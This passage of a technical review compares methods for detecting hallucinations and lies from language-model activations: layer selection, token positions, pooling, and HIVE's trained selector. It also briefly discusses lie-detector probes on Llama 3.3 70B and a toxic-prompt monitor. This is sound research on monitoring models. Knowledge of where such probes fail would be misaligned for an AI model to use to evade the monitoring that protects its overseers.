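Testing on held-out data makes it less likely that a layer is chosen because it scored well by chance, but the chosen layer can still do poorly on a different kind of text. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) used a standard validation procedure to choose layers for several lie-detecting probes on Llama 3.3 70B. For two of the probes, the procedure chose layers 4 and 5, which were weak or close to chance on most of the evaluations. This is probably because the validation examples resembled the training examples in some superficial way that a probe could detect at an early layer.

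### LayerMix

LayerMix, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, extends cross-validation to several layers.

1. Score every layer by the five-fold cross-validated AUROC of a probe.
2. Keep the five layers with the highest scores.
3. Train one probe per chosen layer on all the training data.
4. For a new answer, average the five probes' scores.

Each probe is logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights. If $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the chosen set and $f_\ell$ the probe for layer $\ell$, the final score for an answer $x$ is

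$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal{L}^*} f_\ell\big(h^{(\ell)}(x)\big).$$

The chosen layers tend to be neighbours. For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, they were layers 17 to 21, each with a cross-validated AUROC above 0.93. Averaging helps if the probes make partly different mistakes, and no probe has to learn the extra weights that a long joined vector requires. Scoring all the layers takes about 30 seconds for 5,000 examples, and training the five probes takes another 5 seconds.

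| Method | Layers read | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| LayerMix | 5 | 0.954 |
| Oracle layer | 1 | 0.952 |
| All layers, averaged | 28 or 32 | 0.944 |
| Middle layer | 1 | 0.941 |
| CLAP | 28 or 32 | 0.928 |

#### What the comparison shows at equal budget

LayerMix reads five times as much as the single-layer oracle, so its 0.002 lead doesn't show that it chooses layers better. The oracle is the best single layer, and several layers together can outperform it. Lee and colleagues also varied the budget, and the mean AUROC was 0.952 with one or three layers, 0.954 with five, 0.953 with seven and 0.952 with ten. The one-layer figure is the oracle's, so a layer chosen by cross-validation might do slightly worse. Even so, one good layer seems to achieve almost all of LayerMix's performance.

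The small gain from averaging seems real. Across 25 models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and three datasets per model, LayerMix matched or beat the oracle layer in 72 of 75 cases. But other choices matter more than averaging. On instruction-tuned models, strengthening the penalty on the oracle layer's probe raised its mean AUROC from 0.935 to 0.957, and LayerMix then added only 0.003.

With one layer each, the oracle beats the middle layer by 0.011, which is the most that any choice of a single layer could have gained in these tests. A stricter form of cross-validation changed the estimates by up to 0.010, so this gain is about as large as the uncertainty in the evaluation.

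Lee and colleagues compared LayerMix with two other ways of choosing five layers. Ranking layers by Cohen's d, the distance between the average factual and hallucinated activations relative to their spread, scored 0.943, and favouring a diverse set of layers scored 0.944. LayerMix scored 0.954, a gain of about 0.01 at the same budget, which is good evidence that the choice of layers matters. However, neither alternative is a simple fixed rule, and the Cohen's d ranking selected scattered layers that missed part of the useful band.

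LayerMix was not compared with five layers around the middle, or with five random ones. A block of five centred on the middle layer would have included the best single layer in four of the nine combinations of model and dataset. Averaging would probably help this block too, so it might close part of the 0.013 gap between LayerMix and the single middle layer. Without these comparisons, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from cross-validation and how much from reading five layers instead of one.

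### CLAP and attention across layers

A trained component can also weigh the layers differently for each answer. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLAP, which does this. CLAP compresses each layer's activation at the end of the answer to 128 numbers. A small transformer then processes the compressed vectors as a sequence, with one position per layer, and its output goes to a classifier.

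CLAP's attention weights depend on the activations, as in per-input selection, but CLAP needs every layer for every answer, so it doesn't reduce the budget. In Lee and colleagues' test, it scored below LayerMix in all nine combinations, and its mean of 0.928 was even lower than the middle layer's 0.941. The test was somewhat unfavourable to CLAP because CLAP trained on two thirds of the data in each round instead of four fifths and was designed for answers that models generate themselves.

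On such answers, Suresh and colleagues found that CLAP beat a linear probe on the last layer by a modest 0.1 to 2.5 AUROC points across five models, averaged over their tasks. The last layer is a weak baseline, as Lee and colleagues' figures show, and a further test suggests that the gain did not come from attention. Suresh and colleagues compressed all the layers in the same way, joined them into one vector and trained a linear classifier on it. On Llama-7B, this classifier reached 82.6% on TriviaQA and 86.9% on Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, while a CLAP of similar size reached 82.0% and 86.6%.

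The CLAP paper argues that attention helps when the test questions come from a different domain. On questions about cities, CLAP scored 57.4% against the joined vector's 56.8% after training on TriviaQA, and 55.8% against 54.4% after training on Natural Questions. But these differences are no larger than the variation between training runs, and all four scores are close to chance.

A broader test used twenty pairs of training and test domains. CLAP beat the layer that did best on validation data for four of the five models, by between 1.3% and 3.6%, and lost by 1.6% on the fifth. Suresh and colleagues also trained a probe at every layer and, for each answer, used whichever probe was most confident. This simple rule beat CLAP on two models and, judging by the reported gains, beat the fixed validation-chosen layer on four of the five, though mostly by small margins. This is some evidence that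 choosing a layer for each input can help when the data change, even without a trained selector.

### The limits of paired examples

Lee and colleagues used factual and hallucinated answers supplied by the datasets. This keeps the comparison between layers clean, because every model reads the same text. But a verifier in use judges answers that a model has written itself, and results on the two kinds of answers can differ sharply. In a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TruthfulQA, the best layer's probe reached 0.943 on supplied answers. They then took the direction in activation space that separates the average factual answer from the average hallucinated one, and applied it to answers Qwen had generated. The AUROC was 0.477, slightly worse than chance.

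The pilot shows that this direction doesn't carry over from supplied to generated answers. It doesn't test whether the choice of layer carries over, and a new probe trained on generated answers might work best at the same depth. The separating directions for the three datasets were nearly perpendicular to one another, but the best layers within any one model were never more than two apart. A layer chosen on one kind of data may therefore still be a good choice on another, even when the old probe is useless there.

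Supplied answers can also make the choice of layer look less important than it is. In the study of bias probes, AUROC was nearly 1 at every depth for sentences that differed only in a few key words, but it varied clearly between layers for mixed text. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports at least 0.997 for every probe at its best layer on HaluEval's question-answering data, which leaves almost no room for one good layer to beat another.

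Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of layer matters more for generated answers than for supplied ones. On LLaMA's answers to questions, the worst criterion reached 0.603 and the best 0.725, a difference of 0.122, compared with 0.034 between a random layer and the oracle on supplied answers. However, they did not include the middle layer in their comparison, which was the best fixed rule in Lee and colleagues' tests.

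## Choosing tokens and reasoning steps

The layer studies varied the layer but mostly read one position, usually the end of the answer. A verifier can also vary the position. In a left-to-right model, each new token adds one position at every layer, so a 15-token answer has 15 positions per layer and a long mathematical solution has thousands. The best positions to read depend on where evidence of an error appears, and each common rule makes a different assumption about where that is.

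### Fixed positions

| Rule | Works well if |
|---|---|
| Last token | activations at the end still reflect whatever went wrong earlier |
| First token | the model's uncertainty shows before it has written much |
| Mean over all tokens | the evidence extends over much of the answer |
| End of the first sentence | the answer comes early and later text adds noise |
| Ends of reasoning steps | the activation at the end of each step sums up that step |

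The last token is the most common choice because its activation can draw on the whole prompt and answer. Earlier positions reflect less of the answer, and the last token of the prompt reflects none of it, since its activation is the same for every answer the model might give. A probe on that token can learn which questions the model tends to get wrong, but, as Wang and colleagues point out, it can't tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. The first token of the answer is only slightly better, since its activation reflects at most one word of the answer.

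Averaging uses every position but can dilute the evidence. If one token in twenty has an unusual activation, that activation gets only a twentieth of the weight in the average.

A verifier can also read the token that states the answer, such as "Sydney". Wang and colleagues note that earlier work got its best results this way, but finding that token requires either the reference answer or a second language model.

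### Stopping at the first sentence

Wang and colleagues use the end of the first sentence in place of the answer token, because the answer often appears early in a model's response. A short program finds the first full stop that isn't part of an ellipsis, a decimal, an abbreviation or someone's initials. The table compares the AUROC at the two positions, using FEPoID to choose the layer for each.

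| Question set | LLaMA, last token | LLaMA, first sentence | Mistral, last token | Mistral, first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.671 | 0.858 | 0.847 | 0.850 |
| SQuAD | 0.638 | 0.890 | 0.868 | 0.877 |
| HotpotQA | 0.781 | 0.829 | 0.798 | 0.815 |
| TriviaQA | 0.752 | 0.878 | 0.850 | 0.881 |
| PsiLoQA | 0.786 | 0.921 | 0.903 | 0.921 |
| Mean | 0.725 | 0.875 | 0.853 | 0.869 |

Moving the reading position produced an average gain of 0.150 for LLaMA and 0.016 for Mistral. Mistral usually stops after one sentence, so the two positions are often the same or nearly so. LLaMA tends to write until it reaches the 30-token limit. When asked where a radio station is, it named the Ozark Mountains, repeated this in a second sentence and reached the limit partway through a third. The last token of that answer is "of", which seems a poor place to look for evidence about the location. LLaMA's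 gain was larger than the 0.122 gap between the best and worst layer criteria in the same study.

The rule mainly helps when answers run on. Later text can't change earlier activations, so reading at the end of the first sentence gives the same result as stopping the model there. A developer could do that instead and avoid generating the extra text. Shorter answers also helped methods that don't use activations. On LLaMA, a baseline that uses only token probabilities rose from 0.582 to 0.764 when Wang and colleagues cut the answers short.

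The rule can also judge the wrong claim. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, LLaMA is asked whether two film-makers had the same nationality. It wrongly begins with "No", then notes that both were American and correctly concludes that the answer is yes. Wang and colleagues report the rule's results only for question answering. It would be a poor fit for summaries, where any sentence may contain the error.

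### Reading at the ends of reasoning steps

Because no single sentence in a long mathematical solution settles whether it is right, Li and Zhu's HSRM reads the solution at the end of each reasoning step. It splits the solution at blank lines and at certain line breaks, such as those after a full stop, then takes the activations of the token just before each break and of the last token, up to about 100 per solution. HSRM reduces each activation to 256 numbers, passes the sequence through a two-layer transformer, averages the outputs and converts the average into a score.

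Training uses 64 sampled solutions to each problem. For a correct solution with score $s_i$ and an incorrect one with score $s_j$, the loss is

$$\log\left(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\right),$$

which is 0.69 when the scores are equal and approaches zero as the correct solution moves ahead. Only solutions to the same problem form pairs, so HSRM can't reduce its loss by learning to recognize hard problems.

Li and Zhu varied where the verifier reads, using the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy is how often the solution the verifier scores highest out of eight is correct, and AUROC compares solutions to the same problem.

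| Positions read | Layers read | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | last | 86.1% | 0.691 |
| All step ends | last | 86.3% | 0.714 |
| Last token | last four | 86.3% | 0.715 |
| All step ends | last four | 86.9% | 0.724 |

Reading every step end instead of only the last token raised AUROC by 0.023 with one layer and by 0.009 with four. Scores varied by 0.005 to 0.018 between training runs, so the second gain could easily be chance. Four layers at the last token did as well as one layer at every step end, which for a solution with ten reasoning steps means reading four activations instead of ten. A developer with a small budget might therefore do better to add layers at the last token than to add positions, though these results come from one small model on one dataset.

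Giving HSRM the text as well as the activations lowered its AUROC from 0.724 to 0.707, but in HIVE, a verifier with both inputs did much better than a probe on activations alone. This is probably because Li and Zhu trained their text reader from scratch, while HIVE's was already a capable language model.

They also tried different layers for Qwen3 models of four sizes on GSM8K. Upper layers generally worked best, and the last layer was competitive. In Lee and colleagues' tests on factual answers, however, middle layers did better than the last. The order of the reasoning steps seems to matter little. Li and Zhu replaced the transformer with a simpler network that processes each step separately and averages the results. It had a higher AUROC than the transformer for three of the four models on MATH-500, a harder set of problems, but was clearly worse for two of the four on GSM8K.

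Position mattered more when Qwen3 wrote a long draft before its final solution. Reading only the step ends after the draft, rather than all step ends, raised within-problem AUROC on MATH-500 from 0.669 to 0.736 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 0.672 to 0.884 for the 4-billion-parameter model. Li and Zhu suggest that activations in the draft can reflect mistakes the model later corrects. Accuracy rose by only 1.7 and 0.7 points, respectively. Within-problem AUROC counts only problems with both right and wrong solutions. A model that is usually right may have few of these, which makes the 0.884 less certain.

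HSRM has only a small practical advantage over much simpler scores, such as the solution's total log-probability or its length. Across 16 combinations of model and dataset, its accuracy was on average 0.6 points higher than that of the best simple score. This comparison favours the simple scores, because Li and Zhu picked the best one for each combination after seeing the results.

### HaMI and learning from whole-answer labels

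*Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (Niu, Haddadi and Pang, 2025) introduces HaMI, which chooses different tokens for each answer. This is difficult because the training labels apply to whole answers. A label may mark "The capital is Sydney." as wrong without identifying "Sydney" as the error.

HaMI uses multiple-instance learning, a method for data with labels on groups rather than on individual items. It treats an answer as a bag of tokens and assumes that a wrong answer contains at least a few bad tokens, while a right answer contains none. A small network $f$ reads each token's activation $h_i$ at one layer and gives it a score between 0 and 1. HaMI then keeps the $k$ highest scores. For an answer of $t$ tokens,

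$$k = \lfloor 0.1\,t \rfloor + 1,$$

so $k$ is 1 for answers of up to nine tokens and 2 for answers of 10 to 19.

Let $T^+$ be the top-scoring tokens of a wrong answer and $T^-$ those of a right one. For scores between 0 and 1, the main part of the objective is

$$L = 1 - \frac{1}{|T^+|}\sum_{i\in T^+} f(h_i) + \frac{1}{|T^-|}\sum_{i\in T^-} f(h_i).$$

Minimizing $L$ raises the top scores in wrong answers and lowers those in right answers, where a high score is a false alarm. A second term, $(f(h_i)-f(h_{i-1}))^2$, penalizes large jumps between neighbouring tokens.

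Suppose that partway through training the network gives these scores to a wrong and a right answer.

| Token | The | capital | is | Sydney / Canberra | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Right answer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

With five tokens, $k=1$ and the main term is $1-0.8+0.4=0.6$. Training raises the score for "Sydney" and lowers the score for "Canberra". The other eight scores aren't in this term, but they also change because all the tokens share one network. The largest jump, from "is" to "Sydney", adds a penalty of $0.5^2=0.25$, which pulls those two scores closer together. If the full stop's score becomes higher than that of "Sydney", training raises the full stop's score instead.

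HaMI needs no separate selector because it uses the same scores to pick tokens and evaluate the answer. But tokens outside the top $k$ affect training only indirectly, so a poor early choice of tokens could persist.

#### HaMI against preset positions

The full version of HaMI also multiplies each activation by $1+P$, where $P$ is the fraction of sampled answers that mean the same as the answer being tested. Niu and colleagues compared it with reading preset positions on TriviaQA and SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages).

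| Model and question set | First token | Second to last | Last token | HaMI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 8B, TriviaQA | 0.849 | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.897 |
| LLaMA 8B, SQuAD | 0.774 | 0.778 | 0.804 | 0.826 |
| Mistral 12B, TriviaQA | 0.844 | 0.849 | 0.873 | 0.903 |
| Mistral 12B, SQuAD | 0.799 | 0.807 | 0.825 | 0.837 |

The preset positions probably had the same weighting, because HaMI without it scored only 0.854 for LLaMA on TriviaQA, well below the last token's 0.890. If so, the comparison isolates the effect of token choice, which gained an average of 0.018 over the last token. The weighting gained an average of 0.033. With about 400 test answers per dataset, each score has a standard error of roughly 0.02, so the consistent direction of the differences is better evidence than any single difference.

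HaMI's gain over using the last token was 0.007, 0.030, 0.012 and 0.022 for answers averaging 10, 13.5, 15 and 17.5 tokens. These four results don't clearly support Niu and colleagues' claim that HaMI's advantage grows with answer length.

A cruder way to use every token is to flag an answer if any token looks wrong, but false alarms then add up. If each token of a right answer has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a 20-token answer has a 64% chance of at least one. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What are Models Thinking about?*, tested this rule and found accuracies of 68–75%, rising to 85–89% when they classified overlapping windows of four tokens. But their last-token classifier scored only 51–53%, near chance, whereas other studies find last-token probes quite accurate. Their setup may have put single tokens at a disadvantage, so the result is weak evidence for windows.

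### Pooling features before scoring

Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, retested HaMI and proposed a simpler alternative. HaMI gives each token a score and then picks the highest scores. Their network first converts each token's activation into 256 features, keeps the highest value of each feature across all the tokens, and scores the result once:

$$u_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h_i), \qquad v_j = \max_i\,(u_i)_j, \qquad z = w^\top v.$$

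Max pooling takes the largest value of each feature across tokens, so different features can come from different tokens. Suppose that after ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, one token has features (3, 0) and another has (0, 2), and the score is the sum of the features. A rule that keeps only the highest-scoring token gives 3. Max pooling keeps (3, 2) and gives 5, because it counts the warning signs from both tokens.

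Fujikawa and Sato tested the methods on four sets of short questions and on LongFact, which asks for long factual answers. The table gives mean AUROC. The LongFact answers were up to 1,024 tokens long.

| Method | Short, LLaMA 8B | Short, Mistral 12B | Short, LLaMA 70B | Long, LLaMA 8B | Long, Mistral 12B | Long, LLaMA 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA (last-token probe) | 0.818 | 0.864 | 0.890 | 0.742 | 0.631 | 0.707 |
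| HaMI, unweighted | 0.825 | 0.870 | 0.876 | 0.818 | 0.716 | 0.783 |
| HaMI, weighted | 0.877 | 0.889 | 0.885 | 0.815 | 0.714 | 0.784 |
| Mean of features | 0.847 | 0.882 | 0.879 | 0.851 | 0.728 | 0.742 |
| Maximum of features | 0.866 | 0.897 | 0.900 | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.788 |

In Fujikawa and Sato's tests on short answers, HaMI's choice of tokens brought no overall gain without the weighting. Unweighted HaMI and SAPLMA both averaged 0.857 across the twelve combinations of model and dataset. In Niu and colleagues' tests, unweighted HaMI beat SAPLMA in all of their twelve combinations, by 0.023 on average. Fujikawa and Sato used about twice as much training data for most datasets, and they used the same search over layers for every method that reads activations. Either difference could explain the change in results.

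The plain mean of the features also beat unweighted HaMI for all three models on short answers. If errors showed up in only one or two tokens, averaging should have done worse. The last token may already reflect most of what a 15-token answer contains, and the remaining evidence may be spread over several tokens.

Results differed on long answers, where unweighted HaMI beat SAPLMA by 0.076 to 0.085 and beat a second last-token probe, which did better than SAPLMA here, by 0.047 to 0.070. A last-token probe reads a single activation at the end of a 900-token answer, and an error may be hundreds of tokens earlier. Max pooling had the highest AUROC for all three models. Its large lead on Mistral needs some caution because only 69 of that model's training answers were wrong. The 70-billion-parameter model had only 35 wrong training answers. GPT-5 mini also labeled the answers from its own knowledge,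 without reference answers.

Fujikawa and Sato give a mathematical reason to prefer the maximum to the mean. If only $s$ of an answer's $T$ tokens activate a feature, averaging divides their contribution by $T$ and also shrinks the training gradient. They show that the squared size of the gradient is larger under max pooling by a factor of order $(T/s)^2$. For two informative tokens among 100, the gradient itself would be about 50 times larger. They assume that every other token has a value of exactly zero for that feature, and a larger gradient doesn't guarantee a better probe. Adam, the optimizer they use, also rescales gradients, which probably removes part of the advantage.

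Max pooling depends on converting the activations into features first. When Fujikawa and Sato pooled the raw activations and applied the network afterward, AUROC fell by 0.007 to 0.057, and the maximum did worse than the mean in nine of twelve cases. The individual numbers in a raw activation may mean little on their own, so taking the maximum of each across tokens can produce a vector that doesn't correspond to anything in the answer.

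On short answers, max pooling scored 2,564 to 5,273 answers per second once the activations were available. Weighted HaMI scored less than one per second because it has to generate and compare extra answers.

### Weighting tokens and then layers

These methods still read one layer at a time. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) combines all tokens and layers. Its probes classify the text going into a model, for example to detect toxic requests, so its results don't directly concern whether answers are correct.

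The method has two stages. The first combines the tokens within each layer into one vector, and the second combines the layer vectors into one. In the smallest trained version, both stages use the same kind of gate. For inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and a learned vector $w$, the gate computes

$$s_i = \tanh(w\cdot x_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad v = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i.$$

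The weights $\alpha_i$ are positive and sum to one. Each layer has its own gate for tokens, and another gate combines the layers. For Llama-3.2-3B, the method trains about 100,000 parameters. Meyoyan and Del Corro compared it with plain pooling and with a larger version that uses self-attention, which lets each token's vector draw on the others before pooling. The scores are F1, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that are flagged.

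| Method | Trained numbers | ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | Trained on WildGuardMix, tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pooling | 3,000 | 73.5 | 82.8 | 53.3 |
| Gate | 100,000 | 80.5 | 86.0 | 64.8 |
| Self-attention | 35 million | 84.5 | 88.6 | 72.9 |

Meyoyan and Del Corro attribute the gains mainly to where the probe reads rather than to its size. The table doesn't establish this, because all three versions read every token at every layer and differ in how they combine the activations and in their number of trained parameters. Testing the explanation would require running the same probe on fewer layers or tokens.

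Reading everything added little time, though. On prompts of up to 512 tokens, the gate raised the time to process a prompt and generate one token from 26.4 to 30.9 ms, while running a separate safety model first raised it to between 88 and 123 ms.

### Soft weighting and hard selection

The gate uses soft weighting, in which every input contributes something. HaMI uses hard selection, which counts only the top $k$ tokens. If the scores for the wrong answer about Sydney were gate scores, they would give the five tokens weights of 14%, 16%, 17%, 29% and 24%. HaMI with $k=1$ gives "Sydney" a weight of 100%.

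Meyoyan and Del Corro's gate can't come close to a hard choice. The tanh function keeps every score between −1 and 1, so the largest weight is at most $e^2\approx 7.4$ times the smallest. Across the 29 layer vectors of Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers plus the input embeddings), no layer can receive more than

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+28}\approx 21\%$$

of the weight. A developer who kept only the top few layers after training would therefore discard much of what the classifier had learned to use. A gate without the tanh could produce sharper weights, but it would still compute them from every layer.

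Soft weighting also makes the budget harder to define, because it can combine thousands of activations into a single vector. If the verifier receives only that vector, the input counts as one unit under a limit on what reaches the verifier, but as thousands under a limit on how many activations the system may read.

Hard selection for each input also has to read every place, but it can save storage. HaMI scores each token separately, so a system could score tokens as they appear and keep only the few with the highest scores. Max pooling can also save storage, because the system only needs to keep a running maximum for each feature.

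Hard selection produces a short list of intact activations that a larger verifier can process together with the text, but it makes training harder. Gradient methods can adjust soft weights because they change smoothly with the scores, whereas a top-$k$ list stays the same until one candidate overtakes another, then changes abruptly. HaMI avoids this problem because its selected scores are also its verdict. In HIVE, one network ranks the layer-step pairs and another judges the answer, so an error in the verdict gives no direct gradient for improving the ranking.

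## Training a selector over layer-step pairs

In HIVE, the selector, which ranks layer-step pairs, is trained with a small probe rather than with the verifier. The probe reads the activations at the pairs the selector chose and predicts whether the answer is wrong. Zhao and colleagues use the probe's errors to update both the probe and the selector. They then freeze the selector, use it to choose 16 pairs for every answer, and train the verifier on the activations at those pairs.

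### Scoring each pair

Each layer-step pair provides two compressed activations of 64 numbers each. The first comes from the last position of the answer, and the second is averaged over the positions whose tokens have just changed, or is all zeros if none have.

The same pattern of numbers may mean different things at layers 5 and 25, so the selector appends 16 learned numbers for the step and 16 for the layer, called the step and layer embeddings. The same small network then converts each pair's 160 numbers into a single score. With one hidden layer of 128 units, this network would have about 21,000 weights, a modest number to learn from the 48,902 training answers for Dream on TriviaQA.

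A softmax then converts the scores $s_i$ into positive weights that add up to one:

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. It doesn't change their order, and HIVE sets it to 1. With four candidates and a budget of two, the calculation might look like this:

| Pair | Score | Softmax weight | Chosen | Weight among chosen pairs |
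|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.43 | yes | 0.55 |
| B | 1.8 | 0.35 | yes | 0.45 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.16 | no | – |
| D | 0.0 | 0.06 | no | – |

The last column divides each chosen pair's weight by their total, 0.78.

### Getting gradients through a top-K choice

A small change in a score usually doesn't change which layer-step pairs a top-K selector chooses, so the gradient gives no signal for improving the scores. For example, if K is 2 and pair C's score rises from 1.0 to 1.1 but stays below those of A and B, the selector still chooses A and B, the probe makes the same prediction, and the loss stays the same. The gradient with respect to C's score is zero, even if C would have been a much better choice than B.

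The straight-through estimator gets round this by using a hard choice to compute the prediction and the smooth softmax weights to compute the gradient. In its usual form, each pair's weight is

$$w_i = h_i + \pi_i - \mathrm{const}(\pi_i),$$

where $h_i$ is 1 for a chosen pair and 0 for the rest, and $\mathrm{const}(\pi_i)$ has the same value as $\pi_i$ but counts as a constant when the software computes gradients. The last two terms cancel in the prediction, so the weights are 1, 1, 0 and 0. In the gradient, only $\pi_i$ remains.

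HIVE multiplies each pair's 160 numbers $x_i$ by its weight and adds up the results to get one pooled vector, $m = \sum_i w_i x_i$. The probe, which has a hidden layer of 512 units, makes its prediction from $m$. Let $g_i$ be the rate at which the loss changes as pair $i$ gets more weight in this sum. The gradient for the pair's score is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} = \frac{\pi_i}{\tau}\Big(g_i - \sum_j \pi_j g_j\Big).$$

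Suppose $g$ is −0.2 for A, 0.1 for B, −0.6 for C and 0 for D, so adding more of C would reduce the loss the most. The weighted average is −0.15, and the gradients for the four scores are −0.02, 0.09, −0.07 and 0.01. Training moves each score opposite to its gradient, so C's score rises and B's falls. If this happens for enough answers, C overtakes B and the selector starts choosing C.

This gradient is an approximation because the value for C measures the effect of adding a little of C to A and B, whereas the real switch replaces B entirely with C. The formula also multiplies by $\pi_i$, so a pair with a very low score gets almost no gradient, and its score may stay low even if the pair would be useful.

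The full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} - \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{K} \bar w_j \log \bar w_j .$$

The first term is the cross-entropy between the probe's prediction and the label, reweighted because wrong answers outnumber right ones. The second is the entropy of the chosen pairs' weights $\bar w_j$, which add up to one. Entropy is highest when the weights are equal, so this term favours concentrating weight on a few pairs. Its effect is probably small. With 16 pairs the entropy is at most $\log 16 = 2.77$, and $\lambda$ is 0.001, so the term adds less than 0.003 to the loss. By comparison, a probe that always predicts 50% has an unweighted cross-entropy of 0.69.

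### Passing the pairs to the verifier

For each answer, the frozen selector exports its 16 top-scoring pairs in order of score, with their weights. Zhao and colleagues train a second encoder together with the verifier. This encoder combines each pair's 128 activation numbers with new embeddings for the step, layer and weight. The resulting 16 vectors, called prefix embeddings, go in front of the question and answer. The prompt also lists the 16 pairs by step and layer.

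Zhao and colleagues adapt the verifier with LoRA, which adds small matrices to the model and trains those instead of all its weights. They use the verifier's errors to update these matrices and the encoder, but not the selector.

### Redundant pairs

The scoring network scores each pair separately. If layers 20 and 21 have nearly the same activation at some step, both get similar scores, and the selector may fill two of its 16 places with the same evidence. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the two top-ranked pairs are layer 27 at two adjacent steps. These pairs may or may not contain different evidence, but the scoring network cannot compare them.

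Suppose a developer counts how many of 100 wrong answers a verifier catches when it reads different layer-step pairs. It catches 60 with pair A alone, 58 with B alone and 30 with C alone. Nearly all of the answers it catches with B are ones it also catches with A, so it catches only 63 with A and B together. With C, it catches 20 that it misses with A, so it catches 80 with A and C together. If the budget allows two pairs, ranking them by their individual results selects A and B, although the verifier catches more with A and C.

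Greedy selection avoids this mistake by adding pairs one at a time, each time choosing the pair that contributes most to the set so far. It picks A first. B would then add 3 and C would add 20, so it picks C next.

There is a mathematical guarantee for greedy selection if the value $F(S)$ of a set never falls when a pair is added, and if it is submodular, which means that a pair adds no more to a larger set than to a smaller one inside it:

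$$F(S\cup\{a\})-F(S)\ \ge\ F(T\cup\{a\})-F(T)\quad\text{whenever } S\subseteq T.$$

Let $S^*$ be the best possible set of $K$ pairs, and take $F$ to be zero for the empty set. Adding all of $S^*$ to the current set would raise its value to at least $F(S^*)$. Under submodularity, the gains from adding the $K$ pairs separately sum to at least the gain from adding them all together, so at least one of them closes $1/K$ of the gap or more. The greedy rule takes the largest gain available, so each pick closes at least that much. After $K$ picks,

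$$F(S_{\text{greedy}}) \ \ge\ \Big(1-\big(1-\tfrac1K\big)^K\Big)F(S^*)\ \ge\ \Big(1-\tfrac1e\Big)F(S^*).$$

With 16 pairs, greedy selection gets at least 64% of the best possible value.

A verifier's accuracy need not meet either condition. Lee and colleagues found that joining three layers into one vector gave a worse probe than any of the layers alone. Submodularity also fails when the evidence lies in the difference between two places. In an example from Chang, Yu and colleagues, a diffusion model naming an actor gives the provisional answers "Hugh Mack" at step 40 and "Tom F" at step 43, then the final answer "Tom Hardy", when the right answer is Warwick Davis. Activations from steps 40 and 43 together would show that the model had changed its answer, but either might look unremarkable alone, so a greedy rule could pass over both.

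HIVE's training may reduce redundancy on average. Once the probe can use layer 20, selecting more pairs from layer 21 may not reduce the loss much, and the selector can learn through the layer embedding to score layer 21 lower in general. But the selector can't detect whether the two layers duplicate each other in a particular answer.

A penalty for similar pairs would be difficult to add because HIVE compresses each layer with a different random shuffle and set of signs. Even identical activations from two layers would look unrelated in the stored data, so a developer would first have to use the same projection for every layer.

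### A probe standing in for the verifier

A selector trained through a probe learns to pick the layer-step pairs that help the probe. These can differ from the pairs that help the verifier, which also reads the question and answer. For example, an activation that shows only that the answer is off-topic is useful to a probe without access to the text, but adds little for the verifier. A better selector would score each pair by what it adds to the text, just as greedy selection scores each pair by what it adds to those already chosen.

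The probe also receives less detail than the verifier about the chosen activations. HIVE adds the pairs together, so a value of 3 at one step and 5 at the next gives the same sum as 5 followed by 3. The verifier could tell these cases apart because it receives 16 separate vectors, each with its own step and layer. A pair that is informative only in comparison with another may therefore help the verifier but not the probe.

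Training the selector through the verifier would address both problems, but the straight-through method depends on the pooled sum to keep computation low. With that sum, multiplying any candidate's 160 numbers by a single gradient vector gives how the loss would respond to more of that candidate, whether or not it was chosen. A verifier with 16 separate inputs gives no such value for the other 208 Dream candidates, because they have no place in its input. The developer would have to give every candidate a place during training or use a noisier method, such as trying different selections and rewarding those that worked. Either would add to a pipeline that already takes roughly 70 to 190 hours for each combination of model and question set.

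The probe seems an adequate substitute, since the learned selection beat final-step, uniform and random selection in Zhao and colleagues' ablations. It is unknown how much better a selector trained through the verifier would be.

### Labels from an automatic judge

Training the selector requires labels for which answers are wrong, but not for which layer-step pairs are useful. Human labelling would be expensive for six combinations of model and question set, with up to 88,966 answers each. Zhao and colleagues instead use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a judge. It receives the question, the accepted answers and the model's answer, and marks the answer right only if it means the same as an accepted one. Fixed rules then check the verdict against the accepted answers and sometimes change it.

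To test the automatic labels, two people independently judged 120 answers, 20 from each combination, without seeing those labels. They agreed on 94.17% of the answers and settled the rest by discussion. The automatic labels matched their final judgements on 111 of the 120 answers (92.5%).

The nine mistakes were probably all of the same kind. The sample had 60 answers that the judge had marked right and 60 that it had marked wrong. Zhao and colleagues report a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) of 92.46%, which is only possible with nine mistakes if they all fall in one of these groups. The figure doesn't show which group, but the mistakes seem more likely to be right answers marked wrong, because the judge is instructed to mark an answer wrong when unsure and an unreadable verdict also counts as wrong.

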